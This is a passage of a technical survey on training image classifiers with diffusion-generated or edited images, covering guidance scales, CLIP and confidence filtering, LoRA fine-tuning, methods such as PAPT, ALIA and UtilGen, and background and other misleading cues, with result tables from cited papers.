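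Recognizability and diversity leave much of the difference in classifier accuracy unexplained. Both barely change when the guidance scale rises from 7.5 to 10, yet accuracy falls by almost seven points. Imagen at a guidance scale of 1.5 and Stable Diffusion at 3 have similar recognizability (0.647 and 0.655) and diversity (0.719 and 0.705), but the classifiers trained on their images scored 61.51% and 54.10%.

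These generators date from 2022 and early 2023, so the exact values are dated. Newer ones draw the requested object more reliably. When Zhao and colleagues generated iNaturalist images with SDXL, a 2023 successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an independent classifier had the right species among its top five guesses for 87.48% of them, compared with 75.79% for version 1.5. Generators trained on more detailed captions also follow longer prompts. Some newer generators, such as FLUX.1 [dev], take the guidance value as an input to a single prediction instead of computing separate predictions with and without the prompt, so a good setting for Stable Diffusion has no direct equivalent. Developers have to tune guidance again for each generator, and should judge it by the downstream model's accuracy instead of the look of the images.

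Moderate guidance also worked best in a recent test on unseen conditions, though with the old Stable Diffusion 1.5. *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used VLCS, four photo collections that differ mainly in background and viewpoint, training on one collection at a time and testing on the other three. Average accuracy was 69.47% at a guidance scale of 1, 70.44% at 3 and 68.98% at 5. These differences are small, and the test used an unusually strong version of the paper's method for steering the generator.

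### What filters remove

Lower guidance produces more wrong images, so filtering them out afterwards seems natural. Filters usually rely on CLIP or a classifier.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A CLIP filter measures how similar each generated image is to its prompt and discards the images that score lowest. Zhao and colleagues discard the lowest 10%, along with the 10% that least resemble the real photos that guided their generation, so they remove between 10% and 20% of the images in total. Filtering by prompt similarity catches images in which the subject is missing or garbled. It does little to remove construction cranes from a set meant to show birds, because a building site matches "a photo of a crane" as well as a bird does. To remove them, the developer would have to use CLIP to compare each image with two descriptions,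 "a wading bird" and "a construction machine", and keep the images that match the first better.

A confidence filter uses a classifier trained on the source data and keeps an image only if the classifier gives the intended label a high enough probability. Because the classifier learned the label "crane" from real photos of the bird, it rejects images of construction cranes regardless of the prompt. It may also reject herons, which a CLIP filter could let through. But if all the source photos show cranes in daylight, the classifier may give a low probability to a crane in fog at dusk, and the filter then discards the images the developer most wanted. CLIP was trained on a far wider range of pictures, and mentioning fog in the prompt can even raise a foggy image's score. Still, a bird half hidden by fog may score badly with both filters.

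The evidence on filtering is mostly indirect. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, images made at a guidance scale of 1.5 trained one of the best Stable Diffusion classifiers, yet their recognizability was only 0.484. A strict confidence filter would have discarded many of them. Xu and colleagues measured how often CLIP assigned the intended class to images from several versions of their method. The version that trained the best classifier, with 73.43% accuracy on unseen styles, had 87.5% agreement. Another version had 93.1% agreement but only 72.67% accuracy, and a third had 61.8% agreement and 70.65% accuracy. Some disagreement with CLIP is evidently tolerable. Neither experiment retrained without the doubtful images, so those images might have been harmful, useful or a mixture. Yuan and colleagues did test filtering on edited photos and found that it helped inconsistently. Before choosing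 a threshold, a developer should at least look at what the filter discards in each target condition.

### Fine-tuning the generator on the source data

If the generator hasn't learned a class, prompts and filters won't help much, and the developer has to train with real images of it. Textual inversion does this without changing the generator. The developer adds a made-up word to the prompt, such as S in "a photo of S", and represents it with a vector of adjustable numbers. Training uses the generator's usual task, predicting the noise in real images of the class, but adjusts only that vector. Afterwards, the made-up word stands for whatever the images had in common.

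Textual inversion can learn the background as well as the object. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, it learned the green of the leaves around a ladybird. The generated pictures were mostly green, even when the prompt asked for another setting, and they lost the ladybird's red and black.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes the generator itself, but only slightly. For a weight matrix W in the network, it leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

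$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is 768×768 and the rank is 4, then B is 768×4 and A is 4×768. Training adjusts 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824, so a few images per class can be enough.

*UtilGen* (2025) compares plain Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DataDream, a method that fine-tunes it with LoRA on 16 real images per class. Across eight datasets, training only on synthetic images gave an average accuracy of 22.49% with the plain generator and 33.30% with DataDream. But DataDream's images were less varied. On 100 animal classes from ImageNet, the average distance between images of the same class was 0.524, against 0.582 for the plain generator. The accuracy tests used images like the source data, and there the gain in accuracy was clearly worth the loss of variety. Fine-tuning is riskier when deployment conditions are new, because fine-tuning on clear-day photos makes the generator produce images of clear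 days.

A method from Zhao and colleagues loses less variety. They trained a separate network to represent an image by the features that distinguish its class from the others, which reduces the influence of the background, and gave this representation to the generator along with the prompt. On iNaturalist, the independent classifier recognised 87.48% of the generated images, compared with 27.60% for DA-Fusion, a method based on textual inversion, and 31.09% for a method that leaves the generator unchanged. Diversity was about the same as with the unchanged generator.

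They also trained a bird classifier on five photos per species and tested it on Waterbirds. Adding generated images raised average accuracy from 39.81% to 51.16%. This is weak evidence that generated images help with unfamiliar backgrounds, because the classifier trained only on real photos recognised landbirds over water (43.39%) almost as well as over land (43.68%), and accuracy rose by 9 to 13 points on every combination of bird and background. Most of the gain probably came from having more pictures of each species.

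### Letting the downstream model steer

Prompts, filters and fine-tuning do not identify which images would help a particular downstream model. *UtilGen* estimates each image's usefulness with a small network that takes the classifier's loss on the image and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Training alternates between the classifier, which learns from the weighted images, and the small network, which adjusts the weights to reduce the classifier's error on real validation images. *UtilGen* then fine-tunes the generator on pairs of images to favour the one with the higher weight, and adjusts the prompt vectors and starting noise to produce images with higher weights.

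The small network's only input is the loss, not the image. It works like a confidence filter that learns which level of difficulty is useful instead of always favoring easy images. On the 100 animal classes, accuracy after training only on synthetic images rose from 27.96% with plain Stable Diffusion to 40.94%, and the images were more varied. Adjusting the prompts alone gave 37.96%.

Adding *UtilGen*'s generated images to the real data raised average accuracy over the eight datasets from 34.73% to 62.04%, but the real-only baseline was very weak. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, accuracy was 21.03% with real images alone and 57.53% with the generated images added. Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-50, which started from CLIP's weights, reached 86.62% on CUB without generated images, and their generated images added only three points. *UtilGen*'s validation images also come from the source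 conditions, so the method does not reward images of night or fog.

*Beyond Cropping and Rotation* (Goldfeder, Kaliyur et al., 2026) uses an evolutionary search to choose how to alter real images. The options include conventional operations, using ControlNet to repaint a photo while keeping its edges, depth, segments or colours, and using a 3D model to turn the object by 15 degrees. Each candidate is a small decision tree that applies up to two operations in sequence, with a probability for each branch. The search starts with 14 trees. In each of ten generations, it creates eight more by swapping branches and changing operations at random, then keeps the 14 best. To score a tree, it trains a classifier on the altered images and measures the loss on held-out real ones. When there is only one image per class, none can be held out, so the search instead scores trees higher if their images form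 wide but separate clusters by class.

Goldfeder and colleagues tested this on six datasets with three classifiers, using five classes at a time. With one real image per class, the evolved trees beat both RandAugment and AutoAugment (which also chooses conventional operations automatically) in 14 of 18 cases. They beat both in 10 cases with two images per class, and in only 8 with five. The extra computation is therefore hard to justify beyond the smallest datasets. None of these tests involved new conditions.

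PAPT and PAPT++ aim at unseen conditions. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PAPT, the earlier method. PAPT learns a made-up word for each class by textual inversion, then searches for new styles that have no name. It starts with a few named styles, such as watercolour and oil painting, and learns a vector for a new style whose images should look unlike all the stored styles but still match their class. It then stores that vector and repeats the search.

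PAPT++ extends PAPT by targeting images that are difficult for the classifier. It first generates varied reference images of each class. Over eight rounds, it then fine-tunes the generator with LoRA to produce images that the current classifier gets wrong, and retrains the classifier on them together with the source data. The generator could raise the classifier's loss simply by generating something other than the intended class, so PAPT++ penalizes it for getting worse at removing noise from the reference images.

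The table shows the accuracy on PACS of a ResNet-18 trained on one style and tested on the other three. It includes UDIM, which uses no generator, for comparison.

| Method | Trained on photos | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 34.00 | 58.60 | 66.40 | 27.50 | 46.60 |
| Plus images from "a photo of a [class]" | 40.23 | 59.17 | 68.80 | 66.91 | 58.78 |
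| PAPT | 62.12 | 69.84 | 78.57 | 80.34 | 72.72 |
| PAPT++ | 61.08 | 70.01 | 80.45 | 82.18 | 73.43 |
| UDIM | 60.94 | 80.49 | 80.28 | 65.64 | 71.83 |

Almost half of PAPT's gain over the source data came from the simplest prompt, and about four fifths of that came when the source data were sketches. A classifier trained only on sketches benefits greatly from photos, which are one of the three styles it is tested on. When the source data were photos, which is the more usual case, PAPT++ and UDIM performed about equally. With the larger ResNet-50, however, PAPT++ scored 74.49% in that case and UDIM scored 68.80%.

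Generated images did better on other datasets. On VLCS, PAPT++ averaged 74.21%, compared with 61.95% for the source data alone, and steering by the classifier accounted for about two points of the gain. After training on clean CIFAR-10 photos, it scored 82.34% on versions degraded by noise, blur and similar faults, seven points above the best version of UDIM. On images from wildlife cameras at new locations, it reached 55.18% after training on several other locations, compared with 46.10% for ordinary training. Xu and colleagues report 55.18% as the best result, but their table omits the SMOS method, which their earlier PAPT paper lists at 55.40%.

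They also derive a bound on the error in the target conditions. In simplified form, with all classes equally common, it is

$$R_{\text{target}} \le \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big(\sup_{P \in \mathcal{B}_k} R_k(P) + L_{\max}\,\rho_k\Big)$$

Here C is the number of classes, and 𝓑ₖ is the set of image distributions for class k that the generator can produce while staying close to the reference images. The first term is the classifier's highest expected loss on any distribution in 𝓑ₖ, which training on difficult images is meant to reduce. In the second term, L_max is the largest possible loss, and ρₖ is the total variation distance from the real target images to the nearest distribution in 𝓑ₖ. Searching for harder images does not reduce ρₖ. If the generator cannot produce anything close to the view from a particular camera, the bound stays loose even if the classifier does well on the generated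 images.

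## Editing real training images into new conditions

If a generator can't draw a class well from text, the developer can edit only the conditions in a real photo of it. For example, a photo of a zebra at noon can be changed to show dusk, and the label stays correct as long as the edit doesn't alter the zebra. This approach is most appealing for specialised classes. Michaeli and Fried (2024), in *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation*, note that a generator's training data may contain enough pictures to represent an airplane but not a Boeing 767-200.

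### One photo at three edit strengths

Suppose a photo shows a Boeing 767-200, a twin-engine airliner, on a dry runway, and the prompt asks for the same aircraft in snow. The program can make this edit by partial noising, as in SDEdit. At an edit strength of 0.5, it starts from a mixture of the photo and noise and runs only the last half of the usual denoising steps. The table shows the expected results at three strengths if generating an image from scratch takes 30 steps. It assumes Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, which adds noise more slowly than Ho and colleagues' schedule.

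| Edit strength | Steps run | Weight of the photo | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.91 | Nearly the same photo, with new fine texture and no snow |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.53 | Colours shift towards winter, and the aircraft keeps its shape |
| 0.75 | 22 | 0.24 | Convincing snow, but a partly redrawn aircraft |

Michaeli and Fried show an aircraft photo edited at the two higher strengths, 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.5, little of substance changed. At 0.75, the picture varied more, but the aircraft gained an engine it should not have had. The label "airplane" would still be correct after that mistake, but "Boeing 767-200" would not. The strength at which a label becomes wrong therefore depends on how specific the label is, and a developer can use much stronger edits for broad classes than for aircraft models or bird species.

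In *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2023) introduced DA-Fusion, which combines textual inversion with edits at a strength drawn at random from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Random strengths gave better accuracy than a fixed one, and the method improved accuracy by up to ten points over earlier augmentation when there were only a few labelled photos per class. They also erased the test classes from Stable Diffusion beforehand, so that the classifier could not benefit from the model's training on web photos of those classes. DA-Fusion was an early attempt to use generated images for learning from few examples, and its main tests did not involve new conditions.

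### Editing by instruction

Instruction-based editing replaces the description of a finished picture with a command, such as "put the zebra near a lake". InstructPix2Pix, an early model of this kind, learned from examples that each contained an original image, an instruction and the edited result. According to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), such models receive the source photo through an encoder or a similar mechanism, and the instruction through cross-attention or small added modules. Because the network receives the photo as an input, generation can start from pure noise and still preserve the object. The model has to learn from its training examples which parts of the photo to keep, because no noise level sets how much of it survives.

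*Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026) reports that instruction-following editors make the requested changes faithfully but can also alter regions outside the request, especially at higher guidance. Editing less of the image can limit these unwanted changes. In *InstructMixup*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) edit only the most prominent patches and blend them back into the same photo. They report better results than nine other augmentation methods on tests that include corrupted and partly hidden objects.

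### From one style or setting to the others

In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tested edited images under new conditions using the PACS, DomainNet, OfficeHome and NICO++ benchmarks. OfficeHome has 65 classes of everyday objects, shown as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photos. NICO++ has 60 classes in six settings, including autumn, dim light, grass and water. They trained each classifier on one style or setting and scored it on all the others, which is known as single-source domain generalization.

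Stable Diffusion 1.5 edited the training images into the other styles at an edit strength of 0.75 and a guidance scale of 2. Yuan and colleagues chose these settings by looking at a few edits, without consulting the classifier's accuracy. They compared the results with ten augmentation methods that use no text-to-image model, and with other ways of using Stable Diffusion. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50, in percent, with the simplest prompts (such as "a sketch of an elephant"):

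| Images added to the source data | PACS | OfficeHome | NICO++ | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real-only baseline) | 61.96 | 61.94 | 69.95 | 25.26 | 54.78 |
| PixMix | 67.12 | 61.43 | 69.48 | 25.53 | 55.89 |
| Best of the ten methods on each benchmark | 68.89 | 63.02 | 70.63 | 26.46 | 57.25 |
| Edits by partial noising | 76.43 | 64.66 | 71.12 | 31.94 | 61.04 |
| ControlNet, keeping the edges | 74.49 | 65.44 | 71.50 | 30.01 | 60.36 |
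| InstructPix2Pix edits | 66.82 | 62.32 | 70.27 | 27.65 | 56.77 |
| Generated from text alone | 83.72 | 67.63 | 71.54 | 40.77 | 65.92 |
| Real images from the upstream data | 82.90 | 70.14 | 70.42 | 31.07 | 63.63 |

On average, partial noising scored about five points higher than PixMix, which blends photos with fractals and was the best of the ten other methods. But a developer could choose a different method for each benchmark, and the lead over the best alternative on each one is 3.8 points. Most of the lead comes from PACS and DomainNet. On NICO++, the benchmark closest to an ordinary change in deployment conditions, it was only half a point. It grew to three points when the language model T5 wrote the prompts, probably because a label such as "rock" or "outdoor" gives too little detail about the scene.

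The advantage held with a much larger classifier, ConvNeXt-L, which reached 84.81% on PACS with edits and 80.28% with L2D, the best of the ten methods there. The advantage disappeared when the new conditions were simple image faults. On CIFAR-10 photos degraded by noise, blur and compression, edits raised accuracy from 73.55% to 75.11%, while PixMix reached 78.63%.

### Does the prompt have to name the target?

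In the main experiment, the prompts named the styles used in the test, so Yuan and colleagues repeated it on PACS without generating the test style. For example, when the classifier was trained on photos and tested on sketches, they edited the photos into paintings and cartoons but not sketches. Average accuracy fell only from 76.43% to 76.03%, and they conclude that a precise description of the target is unnecessary.

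The average hides two opposite changes. Leaving out the test style raised accuracy from 73.78% to 80.60% when the source images were sketches, but lowered it from 62.94% to 57.54% when they were photos. That is slightly below the 58.41% that L2D achieved without a text-to-image model. The photo result matters more to developers because they usually have photos.

Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, had earlier studied the same question with several source styles at once. They edited each image into every other source style, which raised average accuracy on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet from 64.3% to 66.6%. Adding edits towards a description of the target raised it to 68.4%, so almost half of the total gain depended on knowing what the target would be.

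### Which design choices mattered

How the generator used the source image mattered most in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Text-only generation, which ignores the source image, gave the best results, beating partial noising on all four benchmarks and by as much as nine points on DomainNet. The difference was largest when the source images were drawings. With DomainNet's quick line drawings as the source, edits gave 15.86% and text-only images 48.42%. An edited image that starts as a few lines evidently stays too close to them, a problem Yuan and colleagues saw at various settings.

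The choice between editing and text-only generation mattered less when the source images were photos. On OfficeHome, edits gave 67.06% accuracy and text-only images gave 66.98%, against 65.99% for real photos alone. The classes in these benchmarks are also all easy to name. If a generator can draw a good elephant from text, starting from a photo of one adds little, so these benchmarks barely test the main strength of editing.

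Michaeli and Fried tested aircraft, cars, birds and textures, where editing should have had more of an advantage. They compared partial noising at a strength of 0.5 with text-only generation, and removed images that a classifier trained on real photos failed to recognise. Text-only generation still beat partial noising on all four, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Conditioning on the edges of a real photo also beat partial noising on all four. Edges preserve the outline that distinguishes one aircraft from another, while letting colour, light and background change.

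Prompts were the second most important factor. Elaborate prompts helped little except on NICO++. When T5 received only the words "art" and "computer", it sometimes described art on a computer instead of a computer drawn as art. Using CLIP to filter out the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of the images brought no consistent gain. Generating up to six images per style added 1.5 points in the one case Yuan and colleagues tried.

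Retrieved photos did better than edits on PACS and OfficeHome, so access to Stable Diffusion's training data could explain the gains there. Text-only generation beat retrieval clearly on DomainNet and narrowly on NICO++.

The generator failed on some conditions. Edited microscope images of tissue and cells looked unrealistic. The generator also could not produce usable images of wheat photographed from above, although its training data contained many pictures of wheat from other angles. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) found a similar limit with 20 photos per class from DomainNet. Generated images improved overall accuracy on unseen styles but barely improved it on quick line drawings, probably because the generator cannot imitate them well.

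### Breaking misleading cues

Yuan and colleagues also tested edits on three misleading cues, using a ResNet-18. The clearest gain was on celebrity portraits in which hair colour predicted gender during training. They generated images of the rare combinations, blond men and non-blond women. When the test reversed the relation, accuracy rose from 77.16% to 86.6% with edits and 90.0% with images generated from text alone. The best of the ten other methods reached 81.96%.

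The texture test used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either shape or texture, the share that matched texture fell from 72.45% to 55.46% with edited training images. The best other method lowered it to 59.25%.

The result for backgrounds is much less convincing. ImageNet-9 places objects from nine broad classes on new backgrounds, taken either from the same class or from a random one. The usual measure of reliance on background is the gap in accuracy between the two. Edits reduced it from 12.48 points to 9.63, and text-only images reduced it to 6.17. But the gap shrank only because accuracy fell on same-class backgrounds. Accuracy on random backgrounds also fell, from 73.54% with real photos alone to 73.33% with edits and 69.63% with text-only images. PixMix barely changed the gap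 but scored 79.76% on random backgrounds, the best of all the methods.

In a separate run, a model trained on edited images scored 77.65% on random backgrounds, and protecting the object with a mask during editing raised the score to 80.62%. *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets* (2026) also found that editing the whole image often damages the object, and got higher accuracy by treating the object and background separately.

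### ALIA and its correction

Yuan and colleagues knew the names of the target styles. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, tried to find suitable conditions automatically. Their method, ALIA, works in four steps:

1. A captioning model, BLIP, describes every training image.
2. GPT-4 condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings that do not mention the class, such as "in a forest in the dark".
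3. Stable Diffusion edits the training photos into these settings, with the class name added to the prompt.
4. CLIP discards pictures that don't show the right kind of subject. A classifier trained on the source data then discards edits that it labels with high confidence, because they either changed too little or turned into another class.

In a notice posted with their code, Dunlap and colleagues reported that a bug in how they saved and loaded trained models had caused an error in their first published results. After they reran the experiments, conventional augmentation beat ALIA on the bird dataset CUB, and text-only generation beat ALIA on a set of aircraft photos when the classifier was a ResNet-50. They dropped the aircraft set, citing various problems with it, and used Waterbirds instead.

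The October 2023 version of the paper includes Waterbirds and puts conventional augmentation ahead on CUB, so it appears to contain the corrected results. Its accuracies, in percent, are:

| Training set | Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 67.51 | 69.16 |
| With CutMix | 77.56 | 69.21 |
| With RandAugment | 72.97 | 72.89 |
| With text-only images | 75.59 | 70.56 |
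| With ALIA's edits | 84.87 | 72.17 |
| With more real images | 74.10 | 73.75 |

Another table in the same paper gives ALIA's accuracy on CUB as 72.70%, but RandAugment's accuracy is higher than both figures. The abstract presents ALIA as better than conventional augmentation, which is true only for the other two datasets.

On the wildlife cameras, edits beat an equal number of added real images by more than ten points. The 2,224 added real images came from different camera locations than the two used for testing, so this does not show that edits are better than real photos of the target. ALIA also had information about the target that the added real images did not provide, because it got its settings from captions of empty background photos taken at the test locations. Those photos were not in the training set. With only seven classes and two test locations, the size of the gain could be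 largely specific to those places.

The real images added on CUB came from the same collection as the source data and did slightly better than ALIA's edits. On Waterbirds, the added real images showed exactly the combinations missing from training, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. They beat ALIA there too, although Dunlap and colleagues say in their notice that they chose the subset to exaggerate the gain from real data. ALIA reached 71.40%, about seven points above the other augmentation methods.

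Dunlap and colleagues' other comparisons suggest that no single editing technique works well on every dataset. On the wildlife photos, InstructPix2Pix often gave animals an airbrushed look or erased much of the scene, and accuracy was 76.23%, compared with 84.87% for partial noising. On Waterbirds, partial noising corrupted or removed the bird, so they used InstructPix2Pix instead. Edit strength also mattered, and on the wildlife photos a strength of 0.3 with weaker guidance gave only 76.11%. The paper lists the strength behind the 84.87% result as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another.

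Unlike Yuan and colleagues, they found that filtering helped, by 1.2 to 2.3 points. But ALIA cannot identify which conditions the classifier gets wrong. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) tries to fix this by using feedback from the classifier.

Michaeli and Fried later ran ALIA themselves with a stronger training recipe. On CUB it scored 82.0%, against 82.5% for the best conventional augmentation, and it also fell short on three of the four other datasets. ALIA did better on a test with a misleading background. In the training photos, every Airbus stood on a road or flew in the sky, and every Boeing stood on grass or flew in the sky. The test included aircraft on the opposite kind of ground:

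| Augmentation | Familiar backgrounds (%) | Swapped backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 88.2 | 10.2 |
| Edits at a strength of 0.15 | 86.9 | 17.7 |
| ALIA | 84.9 | 25.1 |
| New images from edges only | 81.9 | 41.5 |

As the new images departed further from the originals, the classifier did better on swapped backgrounds but worse on familiar ones. Even the best accuracy on swapped backgrounds was below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so all the classifiers still relied heavily on the background.

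### Camouflage on military vehicles

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) tested two much newer editors, Qwen Image Edit 2509 and Flux.2 Dev. The detector had to find military vehicles and identify them among 15 classes. The source data were 360 photos of vehicles without camouflage, 24 per class. In the target conditions, the vehicles were covered with foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised material that changes the vehicle's surface but largely preserves its outline.

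The editors added these coverings to the training photos from text instructions, without any images of the target. People used their judgement to choose the wording and check the results. Each edited image kept the class label of its source photo. A separate detector drew the boxes, and people corrected its mistakes. The test set had 303 real photos from the web of camouflaged vehicles in seven of the classes.

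Stein and colleagues also trained a detector on photos with black bars across 20% to 40% of the image, to separate the effect of realistic camouflage from the effect of hiding part of a vehicle. The table gives mAP averaged over three runs. Edited or barred images made up 25% of the training mix, except in the last row.

| Training images | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral | All camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
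| Real-only baseline | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 | 56.8 |
| With black bars | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.6 |
| With Flux.2 edits | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| With Qwen edits | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 69.9 |
| With fine-tuned Qwen edits | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| With fine-tuned Qwen edits, 50% | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 64.9 |

Qwen's edits raised mAP by 20.1 points on foliage and 14.4 on netting, with no loss on vehicles without camouflage. Black bars gave more than half of that gain on netting but less than a quarter on foliage. Adding the bars to Qwen's edits brought no further improvement, so the edits alone seem to have trained the detector to handle hidden parts.

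Flux.2's edits worked about as well as black bars. It followed the instructions less reliably and drew camouflage that looked sharper than the rest of the photo. Blurring the edits to match did not help, and the choice of editor mattered more here than any attempt to repair its output.

Both editors lacked suitable training data for multi-spectral camouflage, so their edits lowered mAP below the real-only baseline, by 4.5 points for Qwen and 8.9 for Flux.2. Stein and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA on 14 pairs of images. They had no photos of the same vehicle with and without the camouflage, so they used Qwen to remove it from real photos and trained the model to put it back. With an even mix of real and edited images, the detector reached 79.8 mAP, a gain of 4.4 points. The fine-tuning required real photos of the target condition, although the detector never trained on them. Black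 bars at the same ratio gave 77.3 mAP, with a spread of 5.5 points between runs, so it is uncertain whether fine-tuning is better than this method, which takes much less work.

The edits sometimes introduced errors in the vehicles, such as an enlarged or missing gun barrel. Six of the seven test classes have similar barrels, turrets and tracks, so these errors could easily mislead a detector. But discarding the faulty images, about a tenth of the total, made no meaningful difference.

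The proportion of edits mattered much more. At 50%, the detector trained with Qwen's edits scored 61.5 across all camouflage, slightly below the 62.8 for black bars. Stein and colleagues focused on 25% because it gave the best results on the test photos, which a developer facing unseen conditions would not have. Choosing by accuracy on ordinary photos would have led to the same ratio for Qwen, but the margin was only about a point, less than the variation between runs. Detectors trained only on edited images scored 54.9 with Qwen and 30.0 with Flux.2, both below the 56.8 from the 360 real photos.

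## Changing backgrounds and other misleading cues

Edited photos made classifiers rely less on the ground beneath an aircraft, but did not stop them from relying on it. With Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, we can calculate how such a cue misleads a classifier and what it would take to remove it. Its training set contains:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
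| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, or 95%, and would get all 240 exceptions wrong. On the balanced test set, its average accuracy would be 50% and its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Real classifiers also use the bird, but they still rely too much on the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Without the 240 exceptions in the training set, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%.

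### How many counterexamples would remove the correlation?

One remedy is to generate the rare combinations until each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. If a class has n images and a share s of them show the usual background, this takes (2s − 1)n new images. For the Waterbirds dataset, that means 3,314 images of landbirds on water and 1,001 of waterbirds on land. The total of 4,315 is 90% of the number of real images.

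*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) measures the strength of such a link as twice the mutual information between the two attributes. In the original training set, the background provides 0.54 of the 0.78 bits needed to tell which kind of bird an image shows. After the 4,315 new images are added, the background provides no information about the kind of bird, because waterbirds make up 23% of the birds on each background.

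The background stops predicting the bird once waterbirds make up the same share of the images on land as on water, so equal numbers are not strictly necessary. Reaching that point takes at least about 3,606 new images, 1,739 of landbirds on water and 1,867 of waterbirds on land.

Instead of generating images, a developer could give each exception 19 times its normal weight. But the classifier would then train repeatedly on the same 56 waterbirds on land, and could memorise them. Reweighting also wouldn't work if the training set contained no exceptions.

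These counts are for a classifier that cannot tell generated images from real ones. If a classifier can tell them apart, it could apply the background rule to real images and the reverse rule to generated ones. It would then reach 97.4% accuracy on the enlarged training set but still misclassify every real bird with an unusual background. To prevent this, the developer can edit every training image with the same process and choose every background at random.

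### Keeping the object or removing it

In a counterfactual image, one factor of a picture changes and everything that fixes the label stays constant. If z₁ to zₙ are the factors that make up the picture, such as the bird's shape, its pose and the background, the edit changes only one of them:

$$(z_1, \dots, z_i, \dots, z_n) \rightarrow (z_1, \dots, z_i', \dots, z_n)$$

For example, the background of a duck image changes from a pond to a forest floor, while the duck, its pose and the label "waterbird" stay the same. An image generated from the prompt "a duck in a forest" does not meet this definition, because the duck changes too.

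A different kind of training image keeps the pond and removes the duck. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, confusingly use "counterfactual" for this kind and "factual" for images with a new background. An image x without its object has no correct class, so they train the classifier to avoid the original label y, with the loss

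$$-\log\big(1 - p(y \mid x)\big)$$

This loss grows as the classifier gives more probability to the class of the missing object. They compared both kinds of image on ImageNet-9, with about 45,000 training photos. Accuracies are in percent:

| Images added | Ordinary photos | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 71.0 | 51.5 |
| Object removed, gap filled by a GAN | 80.5 | 68.7 | 53.3 |
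| Object removed, gap filled with background tiles | 81.9 | 58.8 | 46.5 |
| Object kept, background pixels shuffled | 83.5 | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| GAN removal and shuffled backgrounds | 81.2 | 71.5 | 58.2 |

Shuffling the background pixels requires no generator, yet it helped three times as much on random backgrounds as removing objects with a GAN. Removal did more to reduce the classifier's reliance on the background. Replacing the original background with one from another class raised the predicted probability of that class by 10.1 percentage points after ordinary training, 9.2 after training with shuffled backgrounds, and 7.4 after training with GAN removal. Chang and colleagues think shuffling also helps by giving the classifier more images of each object to learn from.

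### Separate networks for shape, texture and background

Backgrounds are only one kind of misleading cue. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built a generator (CGN) that can vary an object's shape, its surface texture and its background independently. One network produces the outline as a mask m, another the texture f and a third the background b. A fixed formula combines them:

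$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b$$

The mask is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For ImageNet, each network starts from BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet photos, and is then trained for its own task. The mask network must output values close to 0 or 1, the texture network must match a grid of patches taken from the object, and the background network must produce scenes in which a separate detector finds no object. When all three receive the same class, the combined image must also resemble BigGAN's output. After training, each network can receive a different class, so the combined image can have a mushroom's outline, a barrel's texture and a whale's background.

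The classifier has three outputs, each trained to predict the class given to one of the networks, and it averages them to make its final prediction. Sauer and Geiger first tested the idea on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the digit in training but not in the test. Training on real images alone gave 35.9% accuracy, and adding CGN's images raised it to 95.1%. Adding images from an ordinary GAN instead gave only 40.7%, so the new combinations mattered far more than the number of images.

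On ImageNet, greater robustness came with a drop in ordinary accuracy from 76.13% to 73.98%. On ImageNet-9, the accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds shrank from 7.3 points to 3.3. As in Yuan and colleagues' test, it shrank mostly through a loss of accuracy, with a fall of 2.8 points on same-class backgrounds and a rise of only 1.2 on random ones. At those rates, overall accuracy rises only if more than 70% of the images in deployment have random backgrounds.

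### Cutting out the subject

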